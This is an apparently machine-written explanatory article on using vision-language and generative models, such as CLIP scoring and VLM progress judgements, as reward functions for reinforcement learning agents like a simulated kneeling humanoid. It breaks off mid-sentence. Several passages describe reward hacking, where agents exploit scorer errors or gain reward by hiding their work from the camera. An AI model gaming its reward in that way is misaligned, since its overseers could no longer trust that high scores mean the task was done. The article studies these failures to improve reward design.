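# Language and generative models as reward specification for reinforcement learning agents

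## Telling a learning agent what to do in words

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces the reward. This is easy for a board game, which already defines winning, but nobody has a formula for most things a person might want a robot to do, such as folding a shirt or kneeling down. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to get the reward from an ordinary sentence, using models trained on very large collections of captioned images and video. One approach scores how well the agent's images or video fit the sentence. The other uses a generative model to turn the sentence into a picture or video of the finished task, and rewards the agent for matching it.

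### A humanoid that has to kneel

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to kneel from the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot is a standard model in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with a torso, two arms and two legs, driven at 17 joints (Gymnasium, *Humanoid*). An action is a list of 17 numbers, the turning force to apply at each joint. The simulator then advances time by 0.015 seconds and returns an observation, which in the current version is 348 numbers covering the positions and speeds of the body parts and the forces on them. An observation can also be a camera image. One action and the observation that follows make up an environment step.

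The policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In practice it is a neural network. At the start of training it produces nearly random torques, so the humanoid falls over. After each step, the reward function gives the agent a number. An episode is a series of steps, after which the simulator resets the humanoid to standing. Rocamonde and colleagues used episodes of 100 steps, about a second and a half of movement at the simulator's default timing, and trained for 10 million steps, or 100,000 episodes.

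Training maximises the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early reward worth more than late reward. Rocamonde and colleagues set it to 0.95. Suppose the humanoid earned 1 for every step it spent kneeling and 0 for every other step. Getting down by step 10 and staying there would give a return of about 11.9, and getting down by step 20 only about 7.1, so the best policy kneels quickly and stays down. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that led to higher returns. The agent relies almost entirely on the reward, so if the reward function gives high numbers for something other than kneeling, the agent will learn to do that instead.

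### Why a formula is hard to write

The humanoid comes with a hand-written reward, but for a different task, walking forward as fast as possible without falling:

reward = 5 + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1 × (squared size of the action) − contact penalty

The 5 is a bonus for each step the humanoid stays up, and the last two terms discourage violent effort and hard impacts. Somebody chose each of these numbers and decided that "up" means a torso between 1 and 2 metres above the ground. The torso starts at 1.4 metres, and by default the episode ends when it leaves that range. A humanoid trained on this reward would probably learn never to kneel, since kneeling would lower its torso to about the 1-metre limit.

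A person can recognize kneeling at a glance, but a reward function for it is hard to write. When Rocamonde and colleagues judged videos of their trained agents by eye, they required both knees on the floor, with no loss of balance and no kneeling in mid-air. In code, a first attempt might reward a low torso, but the agent could earn that reward by lying down. Adding a bonus for shins that touch the floor would still reward a humanoid for lying on its face. Adding a term for an upright torso would fix this, but the designer must then weight uprightness against floor contact, and if uprightness counts for too much, the agent does best by staying on its feet.

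A sparse reward, such as 1 for kneeling and 0 for everything else, would be correct, but random torques seldom produce a kneel, so for a long time the agent has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add partial credit for intermediate steps, which makes the reward dense but introduces many of the mistakes. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a toy grid world, where the agent has to keep itself fed and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they intended. The experts tended to grade each situation by how good it seemed, while the algorithm adds up the grades over time. If the reward for drinking is too high, the best policy is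 to stay at the water and drink until the episode ends. Similarly, a bonus for bent knees could lead a humanoid to hold a half-crouch and collect the bonus at every step.

Language models can now write such formulas. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a sentence and an expert's Python description of the environment, and got back a dense reward as code. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained on that code did about as well as agents trained on experts' code, or better. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the environment's source code, had it write 16 candidate rewards at a time, trained an agent on each, and fed a report on the best one into the next round. The resulting rewards beat the experts' on 83% of 29 tasks. Both methods need access to the simulator's variables, because the reward code takes joint angles and object positions as input,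 not images. When Xie and colleagues moved their trained policies to a real robot arm, they had to estimate object positions with a depth camera and a separate vision model. Eureka also needs a trusted score to choose among its candidates, and there is no such score for kneeling. Reward code may still work for kneeling, since Text2Reward taught a simulated four-legged robot to lie down. However, the original instruction didn't specify which way up the robot should lie, and a person had to add that after watching the result.

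An older alternative to writing a reward formula is to ask people to judge the agent's behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reported that their contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips of one to two seconds each. At that pace, one judgement for each of the humanoid's 100,000 episodes would take a person about 80 to 140 hours, and a judgement for every step would take thousands. They called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" and instead trained a second network to predict which clip a person would prefer, using its output as the reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

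Teaching one behaviour this way takes fairly little labour. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. But each new behaviour needs new comparisons, and people have to keep making them while the agent trains. When the researchers used only comparisons from the beginning of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any.

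### Two ways to use the sentence

After each step, the simulator renders a picture of the humanoid, and a pretrained model scores how well the picture fits the text "a humanoid robot kneeling". This score is the reward. Ideally, a half-crouch scores higher than standing and a proper kneel scores higher than either, without anyone having to define kneeling by hand.

This works only if the scorer can rank pictures unlike those in its training data. That data contains many kneeling people and probably very few MuJoCo humanoids, and an agent in training gets into postures that no one has photographed. Scoring errors also do not average out, because the learning algorithm moves the policy toward whatever scores highest. If a single wrong posture gets a high score, training can converge on it, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

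In goal generation, a model turns the same sentence into an image of a kneeling humanoid, or a video of one kneeling down, and the agent is rewarded for resembling it. The image or video has to show the agent's own body and surroundings. If it shows a chrome android kneeling in a temple, the reward will depend on the chrome and the temple as well as the pose. The pose also has to be one that the simulated joints can reach.

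A person can look at a generated picture before training starts and discard it if it is wrong, whereas a scorer is harder to inspect. But the system still has to measure how closely the agent's view resembles the picture, and raw pixels are a poor measure when the camera or lighting differs. Many systems therefore compare the two images with a pretrained image model, which, like a scorer, has to cope with unfamiliar images.

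Neither approach can recover what the sentence leaves out. Rocamonde and colleagues counted a kneel only if both knees were on the floor, but their prompt does not mention the number of knees, so a humanoid on one knee would also fit it. They acknowledge that the reward will be wrong if the text does not contain enough information about what the person wants.

### How the models are trained

Models that relate images or video to text go under the name of vision-language models, or VLMs. The one behind most early work on scoring is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built from two neural networks. One network turns an image into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text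 from the internet and trained both networks together on batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch every image has one right text and 32,767 wrong ones. Training turns the vectors of true pairs toward the same direction and pushes the others apart. The measure of agreement between an image vector u and a text vector v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between CLIP's image and text vectors equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Once CLIP is trained, anyone can compute this similarity for a new image and a new sentence without further training on the task. Researchers call this zero-shot use, and it makes CLIP attractive as a source of reward.

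CLIP's training method also suggests that such a reward will be weak at distinguishing similar poses, which a reward for kneeling has to do at every step. A batch drawn from all over the internet seldom contains two pictures of the same robot with its knees at slightly different angles, so CLIP can do well in training without learning to tell them apart.

CLIP's successors keep its two networks but change how they are trained. SigLIP replaces the choice among all the texts in a batch with a separate match-or-no-match decision for each pair, which makes the result depend less on batch size, according to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025). SigLIP 2 adds training objectives that help the model locate things within an image, as *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. The gains over CLIP are moderate. *A Strong Baseline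 for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) paired different image networks with the same language model. At equal image resolution, a SigLIP 2 network averaged 53.1 over eleven benchmarks and an original CLIP network averaged 49.8. *When Does Sharing Work?* (November 2026) still described training on matched images and texts as the dominant paradigm for general-purpose visual representations.

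Other VLMs answer in text. Their builders usually attach an image network trained like CLIP's to a language model, often through a small connecting network, then train the combination to produce correct text about an image, such as a caption or an answer to a question. A user can show such a model a frame and ask whether the robot is kneeling, or how far it has got on a scale from 0 to 10. This is much slower than using CLIP. *Reward-Zero* (2026), a method that scores frames with CLIP, puts the CLIP comparison at about 5 milliseconds a frame and captioning with a VLM at about 2 seconds. At those speeds, processing 10 million frames one after another would take about 14 hours with CLIP and 231 days with captioning.

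Diffusion models produce images, and they do it by removing noise. In training, their builders take a captioned image, add random noise of a known strength, and have a network predict the noise from the spoiled image and the caption. For noise ε, caption c and an image xₜ spoiled to noise level t, training minimises

‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the user starts from pure noise and has the network remove a little at a time, with the caption guiding each round. Video works the same way with a stack of frames in place of one image. Other video models predict each frame, or a piece of it, from what came before. A generative model can also serve as a scorer, because the size of its prediction error carries some information about how well the images fit what it has learned.

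A world model is a network trained on recordings of an agent's observations and actions. It predicts the next observation from the observations so far and the next action. Unlike a video generator, which can show a humanoid kneeling, a world model shows what a particular set of 17 torques will do to this humanoid. An agent can train on these predictions, and a reward function can score the predicted images much as it scores rendered ones.

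### The first attempts with CLIP

Early results with language were poor. A goal image for a robot usually requires a person to do the task first, so Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, looked for goals that are easier to provide, including sentences, sketches and pictures from the internet. For their main test, they took recorded frames from a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm opens doors and turns knobs, ranked the frames by similarity to the goal, and counted how many of the top 25 showed the task done. Each ranking used frames from attempts at a single task, and the robot did no learning in this test.

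| Goal given to CLIP | Share of top 25 frames showing the task done |
|---|---|
| Image from the same kitchen | 90.8% |
| Images from the internet | 60.7% |
| Drawings | 41.9% |
| Sentence | 9.8% |
| Random choice | 11.4% |

With sentences, CLIP did slightly worse than chance on average. It reached 46% on one door but found no correct frame for either knob. The gap between the first two rows matters for goal generation because it suggests how much less useful a goal picture is when it shows a different kitchen. Internet pictures were still good enough to learn from. A policy trained on recorded data, with similarity to selected internet pictures as the reward, reached about 91% of an expert's return, compared with 81% for plain imitation of the same data.

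In *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022) trained agents on goals described in sentences. Plain CLIP similarity was a good enough reward for balancing a double pendulum. It failed when the goal was a spatial relation, such as pushing one puck close to another or stacking a yellow block on a red one. In one sequence of images, the similarity rose as a blue object approached a yellow one, then dropped at the closest point, where the reward should have peaked.

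To solve this problem, they fine-tuned CLIP, training it further on data from the task. They moved the robot arm at random, used CLIP itself to find the named objects in each image, and applied simple rules to write captions such as "on the left of" or "on top of" from the objects' coordinates. With the fine-tuned model providing the reward, agents learned pushing, stacking and placing about as well as agents whose reward came from the objects' true positions. The method needed no human labels, but it required images from the agent's own environment and a list of the objects in advance. The following year, Rocamonde and colleagues got a humanoid to kneel using CLIP without fine-tuning, but only with the largest of the four model sizes they tried.

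## Scoring each image against a sentence

Rocamonde and colleagues left the learning algorithm as it was and changed only where the reward comes from. To teach the humanoid to kneel, their program works as follows:

1. The user writes the prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling". CLIP's text network turns it into a vector once, before training begins.
2. The policy controls the humanoid in the simulator. For each environment step, the program stores the state, the action and the state that followed, and leaves the reward blank.
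3. Once 3,200 steps have piled up, which is 32 episodes, the program renders a picture of each state, and CLIP's image network turns the pictures into vectors.
4. The program fills in each blank with the cosine similarity between that step's image vector and the prompt's vector.
5. The learning algorithm uses the labelled steps to update the policy, making 100 updates for every 100 environment steps.

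Steps 2 to 5 repeat until training ends. The rewards can arrive late because the algorithm, soft actor-critic, learns from stored past experience and not only from what the agent has just done.

In this line of work, the policy learns from the simulator's own variables, such as joint angles, and only the reward comes from images, as Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, which uses the same arrangement. Training therefore needs CLIP and a camera, but the finished policy needs neither.

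*ReCAST* (2026), a paper on training image generators, explains that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, so their cosines fall in a narrow positive band. A good kneel and a bad one therefore get similar rewards. Positive rewards also cause a problem in the many simulated tasks that end the episode when the agent fails. An agent that earns something positive at every step will learn to avoid failing, whatever the prompt. In CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced, an agent could learn to balance the pole from a completely unrelated prompt. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early endings from their control tasks for this reason.

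### Adding a neutral prompt

An image vector reflects everything in the picture, including the lighting, the floor and the robot's colour. These details can lower its similarity to the prompt even though they have nothing to do with kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues address this with goal-baseline regularization, which adds a second prompt, "a humanoid robot", that describes the scene without the task. The direction from the neutral prompt's vector to the goal prompt's vector should then represent kneeling alone, and the reward can measure how far the image vector has moved in that direction.

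Let g, b and s be the vectors of the goal prompt, the baseline prompt and the image, each scaled to length 1. Let L be the straight line through b and g, and let proj s be the point on L nearest to s. Rocamonde and colleagues define the reward as

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj s + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the projection. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 s·g for vectors of length 1. To see what other values do, split the gap between s and g into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras,

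R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖proj s − g‖² − ½ (1 − α)² ‖s − proj s‖²

The distance along the line measures how far the picture falls short of kneeling, and it always counts in full. Raising α shrinks only the penalty for distance off the line, which should reflect the background and everything else the two prompts have in common.

A made-up example in three dimensions shows the effect, with g = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the third coordinate representing clutter. A humanoid kneeling in a cluttered scene has the image vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), and a humanoid that is just standing has the vector b. Their plain cosines with g are 0.6 and 0.8, so standing gets the higher reward.

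Full projection moves each image onto the line from b to g, which has direction g − b = (0.2, −0.6, 0) and squared length 0.4. The kneeling image lands a fraction (s − b)·(g − b) / 0.4 = 0.32 / 0.4 = 0.8 of the way along it, at the point (0.96, 0.12, 0). The squared distance from there to g is 0.016, which gives a reward of 0.992. The standing image is already on the line, at b, so its reward stays at 0.8 and the kneeling image now correctly ranks above it.

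However, full projection throws away too much. Consider a third image, (0, 0, 1), which has nothing in common with either prompt.

| Image | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, cluttered scene | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Standing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated to both prompts | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

When α is 1, the unrelated image scores higher than the standing humanoid, because the point on the line nearest to it happens to be halfway along. With these numbers, only values of α between about 0.3 and 0.6 put all three images in the right order. Rocamonde and colleagues similarly found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1 in practice. They warn that the direction from b to g may not capture everything relevant, so they treat α as a setting to tune.

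At α = 1, the reward depends on the image only through s·g − s·b, the similarity to the goal minus the similarity to the baseline. The baseline prompt therefore cancels the effect of clutter that lowers both similarities equally. Several later methods use the same subtraction in a different form.

### A cart, a car and a humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues first tried CartPole and MountainCar, two control tasks for which a correct reward is known. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to reach a flag at the top of a hill. Before training, they plotted the CLIP reward against the pole's angle in CartPole and the car's position in MountainCar. The CartPole reward peaked with the pole upright at every projection strength. The MountainCar reward peaked in roughly the right place but was poorly shaped on the way there, so it gave the car little guidance.

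They suspected that the graphics were the problem, because MountainCar's standard picture is a simple line drawing and CLIP learned mostly from photographs. When they rendered the car and mountain with realistic textures and also applied the projection, the reward curve resembled the slope of the hill. For most values of α, agents then solved CartPole and the textured MountainCar every time, but the team could not train a successful agent on the original MountainCar.

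According to the appendix, the agent in these two control tasks "receives a negative reward" for dropping the pole and a positive one for reaching the flag, in place of the early endings. It is unclear from the appendix whether these rewards were part of training or only of evaluation. If the agent trained on them, the tasks are a weaker test of CLIP than they appear.

The humanoid is the more interesting test because seven of its eight tasks had no existing reward function. Each prompt began with "a humanoid robot" and, according to the appendix, was the first wording the team tried.

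| Rest of the prompt | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| kneeling | 100% |
| seated down, meditating in the lotus position | 100% |
| standing up | 100% |
| standing up, with both arms raised | 100% |
| practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits | 100% |
| standing up with hands on hips | 64% |
| standing up, with its arms crossed | 0% |
| standing up on one leg | 0% |

Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that the humanoid failed to learn to cross its arms or put its hands on its hips because these poses look much like simply standing, and CLIP can't distinguish them. That weakness would be expected given how CLIP was trained. They suggest that the humanoid failed to stand on one leg because its feet are round, which may make the pose very hard or even impossible in the simulator.

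None of the results in the table used the neutral prompt. When the team tried it on the three failed tasks, α = 0.2 made little difference and larger values made the results worse. On kneeling, though, projection brought the reward closer to human labels, mostly for the smaller CLIP models. Goal-baseline regularization therefore had no part in the humanoid's successes, and the evidence for it comes from MountainCar and from scoring labelled images.

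The graphics mattered much more. The team had recoloured the humanoid and its background to look more realistic, and had replaced the standard camera, which follows the robot, with a fixed one pointing slightly downward. They then undid these changes for the kneeling task:

| Textures | Camera | Kneeling success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Realistic | Original | 91% |
| Realistic | Fixed | 100% |

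The robot and the prompt were the same in all three rows. A user who had tried only the standard graphics might reasonably have concluded that the method did not work. The team did not report results for the fixed camera with the original textures, so it is unclear how much the camera alone would help.

### How far to trust the percentages

A success rate of 100% here means that one person, an author of the paper, watched 100 episodes from one trained policy and judged that the humanoid held the pose for at least half of each. Rocamonde and colleagues admit that the protocol is "very basic and might be biased", and they posted videos so that others could judge. Bias is probably a small problem for the splits, which are hard to mistake, and a larger one for hands on hips, where the rater had to decide whether the hands were on the hips or too high.

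The choice of policy matters more. The team ran each task with four random seeds, saved a copy of the policy every 128,000 steps (about 78 times per run), and evaluated only the copy with the highest CLIP reward. The table therefore shows what the best of roughly 300 saved policies could do, but not how many of the four runs learned to kneel, which a user who can do only one run would want to know.

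This selection used no human judgement, though, so anyone could do the same on a task with no ground-truth reward. It also favours reward hacking, if there is any, because a policy that exploited CLIP's errors would have a high CLIP reward. The selected policies did kneel, which is some evidence that CLIP gave its highest scores to the right behaviour. In *VLM-RM*, a summary of the project, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) say they were somewhat surprised to find so little reward hacking. They had seen behaviour that looked like it in early experiments with smaller CLIP models, but it went away with bigger ones.

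The team also tuned the learning algorithm's settings on kneeling before using them for every task, so the other four successes are better evidence that the method works for new poses.

### What the user has to choose

A prompt should describe what the finished task looks like. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) compared four wordings for an agent that had to open apps on a simulated Android phone. "Screenshot of [app] on Android" produced better agents than "Open [app]". They attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which describe pictures and rarely give orders. *Reward-Zero* also recommends describing end states, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". Its evidence comes from models that caption the image first. When given a command, these models tended to repeat its wording even before the robot had done anything.

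Some goals, such as "drive safely", are hard to picture. *LORD* (2024), a method for training driving agents, instead uses the prompt "a collision is happening", which is much easier to picture, and rewards the car for staying away from what it describes. Rewarding only crash avoidance gives the car no incentive to move, so *VLM-RL* (2024) pairs a description of a clear road with a description of a collision. Rocamonde and colleagues' neutral prompt differs from these negative prompts because it describes where the agent starts, not what it should avoid. *DriveMind* (2025) criticizes their method for lacking negative goals, warning that it may reward unsafe states that partly match the target.

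The camera has to show whatever the prompt is about, and the best position changes with the task. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained humanoids with a reward that combined the task's own reward with scores for short videos, and compared four fixed cameras. On running, the camera at 180 degrees gave an average return of 875 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 568 at 270 degrees. On a difficult sitting task, the camera at 270 degrees did better, with 724 compared with 452 at 180 degrees, probably because a side view shows the gap between the robot and the chair. These are averages of three runs, and some vary widely, but the differences are large enough to justify trying more than one view.

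Depth is a particular problem because a hand in front of an object can appear to touch it, which would give the agent a false positive reward. For a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target, Koussios and colleagues used a view from directly above and ignored height because they judged that current VLMs perceive depth poorly.

Textures are the easiest of these choices to change in a simulator. The policy's observations don't include the image, so recolouring the scene affects only the reward, not the physics or the policy's input. On a real robot the images are already photographs, so this obstacle should mostly disappear, although images of an unusual laboratory may still be unlike those CLIP was trained on.

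The remaining setting, α, is hard to tune on a task with no ground-truth reward, because each value would need its own training run and a person to judge the result. It takes less work to score a range of known states before training, as Rocamonde and colleagues did for the cart and the car. If the reward does not rise as the images get closer to the goal, the user can change α, the prompt or the camera in minutes. This check covers only the states the user included, and the agent may reach others during training.

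### Later versions of the method

Rocamonde and colleagues published in 2023, and since then other researchers have mostly kept the CLIP comparison and added something to steady it. Baumli and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned the similarity into a yes-or-no reward. They compare the image with the goal and with a set of other tasks from the same environment, and compute

p = exp(s·g / τ) / Σ exp(s·l / τ)

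where the sum runs over the vectors l of all the descriptions, including the goal, and τ controls how sharply p responds to differences. The agent gets a reward of 1 when p passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Anything that raises or lowers all the similarities equally cancels out of p. With a single alternative description b, p depends only on s·g − s·b, just as full projection does.

They trained agents on phone tasks and on household tasks such as finding and lifting objects, and the true reward rose along with the CLIP reward. The gap between the two stayed steady, and they never saw the true reward fall while the CLIP reward kept rising. Their version needs a list of plausible alternatives. It also gives no partial credit, so the agent must reach the goal by chance before it can learn anything.

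*Reward-Zero* keeps partial credit but replaces the neutral sentence with the first frame of the episode. Its score is 0.7 times the similarity to the goal text minus 0.3 times the similarity to that first frame, so an agent is rewarded for making the scene look different from how it began. On frames from six successful robot episodes, the score distinguished the end from the beginning all six times. Between consecutive stages, it rose in only 13 of 18 cases, compared with about 9 expected by chance, and it did worst when the objects were small. When training agents, *Reward-Zero* adds the score to a hand-written reward.

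In August 2026, Koussios and colleagues retested the original method with a small CLIP model of 86 million parameters. Without fine-tuning, an agent trained on the model's rewards could not learn to solve even CartPole. They then fine-tuned CLIP during training, using facts about the task that require no labels. For example, a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left should get the same reward as one leaning 15 degrees to the right, so they adjusted the model until an image and its mirror image scored alike, while an upside-down image scored differently. With the fine-tuned model, the agent learned to solve CartPole.

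In their main comparison, which also covered MountainCar, a reaching arm and a robot hand turning a cube, fine-tuning beat both the plain CLIP reward and goal-baseline regularization. But for this comparison they had first trained the CLIP model on the true reward until it could partly solve each task. The results therefore show that fine-tuning improves a mediocre reward, but not that a user with only a sentence would get a usable one. They also report that their method can't help when the model fails to interpret the scene at all. They left out the humanoid because it has no ground-truth reward, so their results aren't evidence for or against the kneeling result.

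### What one image cannot show

The humanoid succeeded only at poses, because a reward computed from one image is the same for every situation that produces that image. A humanoid in mid-stride can look the same whether it is running fast, slowly, or even backward. A single image also doesn't show the order of events. If the task is to open a drawer and then close it, the final image shows a closed drawer, as it was before the agent did anything.

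Adding up the rewards over an episode does not help. Suppose that running alternates between picture A, with the left leg forward, and picture B, with the right leg forward, and that CLIP scores them 0.30 and 0.28. Over 100 steps, without discounting, alternating earns 29 and freezing in picture A earns 30. If the scores were equal, freezing would earn as much as running. Whatever scores the single images get, alternating cannot earn more than holding the highest-scoring pose, if the agent can hold it.

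Luo and colleagues observed something similar on a set of simulated humanoid tasks when they added an image-and-text reward, modelled on Rocamonde and colleagues', to each task's own reward. The average return fell from 648 to 15 on running and also fell sharply on stair climbing and sliding, but it hardly changed on walking. The added reward helped with standing and two balancing tasks but hurt both sitting tasks, so the harm was not limited to movement tasks.

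The comparison puts the original method at somewhat of a disadvantage. To save compute, Luo and colleagues rendered only one episode in nine and trained a separate network to predict the CLIP scores for the rest. They also used a CLIP model of a size that had failed to train an agent to kneel in 2023. Better scores might have helped the agent learn the sitting tasks, but they could not have specified which way or how fast to run. Rocamonde and colleagues had themselves suggested that tasks beyond poses would require a model that encodes video.

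## Scoring a whole episode against a task description

A reward function needs more than one image to recognize running, or a drawer that opens and then closes. A program can turn the whole video into a vector and compare it with the task description, or compare the description with a written account of the episode. It can also ask a VLM that answers in text to judge the episode or pick the better of two moments.

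### Comparing a video with the sentence

The smallest change to the CLIP method is to replace the image network with a video network. In 2023, Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, in *RoboCLIP*, did this with S3D, a model trained on short clips of people doing everyday activities, each with a text description. Their program works as follows:

1. S3D's text network turns a description such as "robot closing green drawer" into a vector.
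2. The agent acts for an episode of 128 steps, and the program stores an image from each step.
3. The program keeps 32 of the 128 images, because S3D learned from clips of that length.
4. S3D's video network turns the 32 images into a single vector.
5. At the last step the agent receives the dot product of the two vectors as its reward. At every other step it receives 0.

S3D's training clips contain no robots, so the team first checked whether it could follow simulated ones. For each of several tasks, they recorded ten videos in which the robot succeeded to varying degrees, and measured how well the S3D score correlated with the true reward. For each task, the matching description gave the highest correlation. The descriptions included both opening and closing a green drawer, which look the same in a single image of a half-open drawer.

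RoboCLIP then trained agents from text alone to close a drawer, close a door and press a button. They earned more than twice the true reward of agents trained with two imitation methods, even though those methods could use the simulator's variables. The comparison somewhat favours RoboCLIP, because each imitation method had only one demonstration and such methods usually need many. Each task is also a single short movement. The prompt for the door was "robot closing black box", presumably because the simulated door looks like a black box.

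A single score per episode does not show the learning algorithm which of the 128 actions led to it. It also does not reward partial progress unless the video network happens to score a half-closed drawer higher than an open one.

### Describing the episode in words first

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced ELLM, a method that compares text with text. Its authors tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, where the agent had no instruction and had to find useful things to do:

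1. A language model reads a description of the agent's situation and suggests goals, such as cutting down a tree.
2. The agent acts, and a captioner describes in words what it has just done.
3. A text network turns the caption and each suggested goal into vectors.
4. If the caption is similar enough to a goal, the agent receives the similarity as its reward. A goal it has already achieved in that episode earns nothing more.

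Agents trained this way unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per episode, compared with about 9 for agents that drew from the game's own list of valid goals. A user who already has an instruction can skip the suggestions and compare each caption with it.

Since both vectors come from the same text network, this method avoids the gap between CLIP's image vectors and text vectors. A person can also read the captions to see why the agent was earning reward. But the reward can only reflect what the caption mentions. If the task is to put the red block on the blue one and the captioner writes "the robot moves a block", the reward can't reflect whether the robot succeeded. The text network may also give similar vectors to "red on blue" and "blue on red", which contain the same words. *Reward-Zero* found in its tests that captioning models tend to repeat a command they have been shown, so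 it is safer to keep the instruction out of the captioner's prompt.

### Asking for a verdict or a progress score

A VLM that accepts several images can itself compare an episode with the task description. The program samples frames from the episode, adds the instruction and a scoring guide, and asks the model whether the robot succeeded or how far it got. It then extracts the answer from the model's text and uses it as the reward. A yes-or-no answer gives a sparse reward, while a progress score gives some credit for a partly finished task.

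Whole-number scores are coarse, but the program can recover more detail by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to the answer 3, 0.3 to 4 and 0.2 to 5, its most likely answer is 3, but the weighted average is 3.7. Two episodes that would both get a 3 can then earn different rewards. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tested a continuous score of this general kind on 500 pairs of robot episodes. The score identified the better episode 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for discrete scores from the same VLM. Some of that gain probably comes from breaking ties.

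A VLM can provide a reward at every step by scoring the task progress shown in each frame. If it receives the frames in order, it may simply give later frames higher scores, since most videos of a task show it advancing. Generative value learning (GVL) shuffles the frames first, so that the model has to score each one by what it shows.

Shuffling does not solve the whole problem. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 videos of real robots, including many failures, and had annotators mark when the robot completed each part of the task and when it undid one (a setback). They then tested whether the scores from 27 models, including GVL, rose and fell at the right moments. No model tracked the setbacks reliably. The best model overall, GPT-6.1 Sol comparing two moments at a time, detected 36% of the setbacks, and only about a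 third of the setbacks it reported were real.

General-purpose VLMs detected dropped objects more often than objects put down in the wrong place. A drop is visibly a failure, but a wrong placement looks like success unless it is checked against the instruction. Many models also reported progress when the camera did not show the task, and none of the systems had a way to report that the view was inadequate. An agent trained on such scores could be wrongly rewarded for hiding its work from the camera.

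### Asking which of two images is closer to the goal

A score of 3 out of 5 depends on where the model draws the lines between levels. A comparison needs no such lines. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) therefore follows the method of Christiano and colleagues, who trained a reward network on people's choices between clips, but replaces the people with a VLM and the clips with single images:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores images of what happened.
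2. The program picks pairs of images and asks the VLM to describe how well each one achieves the goal.
3. A second prompt, containing that description, asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no clear difference.
4. The program trains a reward network on the labelled pairs.
5. The reward network scores the agent's images, and the policy trains on those scores. The cycle then repeats with new images.

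*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same labelling to recorded data, leaving out the pairs marked −1. The method first trains the reward network, then uses it to label the whole dataset with rewards, and finally trains a policy on the labelled data without further interaction with the environment.

The reward network turns comparisons into numbers through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired choices. If r(s) is the network's score for image s, the probability that image i beats image j is

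P(i beats j) = exp r(sᵢ) / (exp r(sᵢ) + exp r(sⱼ))

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the VLM should choose the first image about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the VLM's actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to both leaves the probability unchanged.

The VLM processes only the sampled pairs, and the much smaller reward network scores every other image. The network can partly average out the VLM's occasional random mistakes because it fits many comparisons, but consistent mistakes will end up in the reward.

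*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in scoring each image separately. First, the scores shift as the network retrains on new images, so the same image can earn a different reward later in training. Second, some tasks have no consistent ranking of images. In the paper's RingWorld test, an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a loop. If each position has to score higher than the one before it, the starting point has to score higher than itself after a full lap.

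Their solution is to train a second network on the same VLM labels. It compares the current image with one from k steps earlier and gives +1 for clear progress, −1 for clear regression and 0 when it is unsure. To count as clear, the result has to hold when the two images swap places. The full reward is a weighted average of the two networks' outputs:

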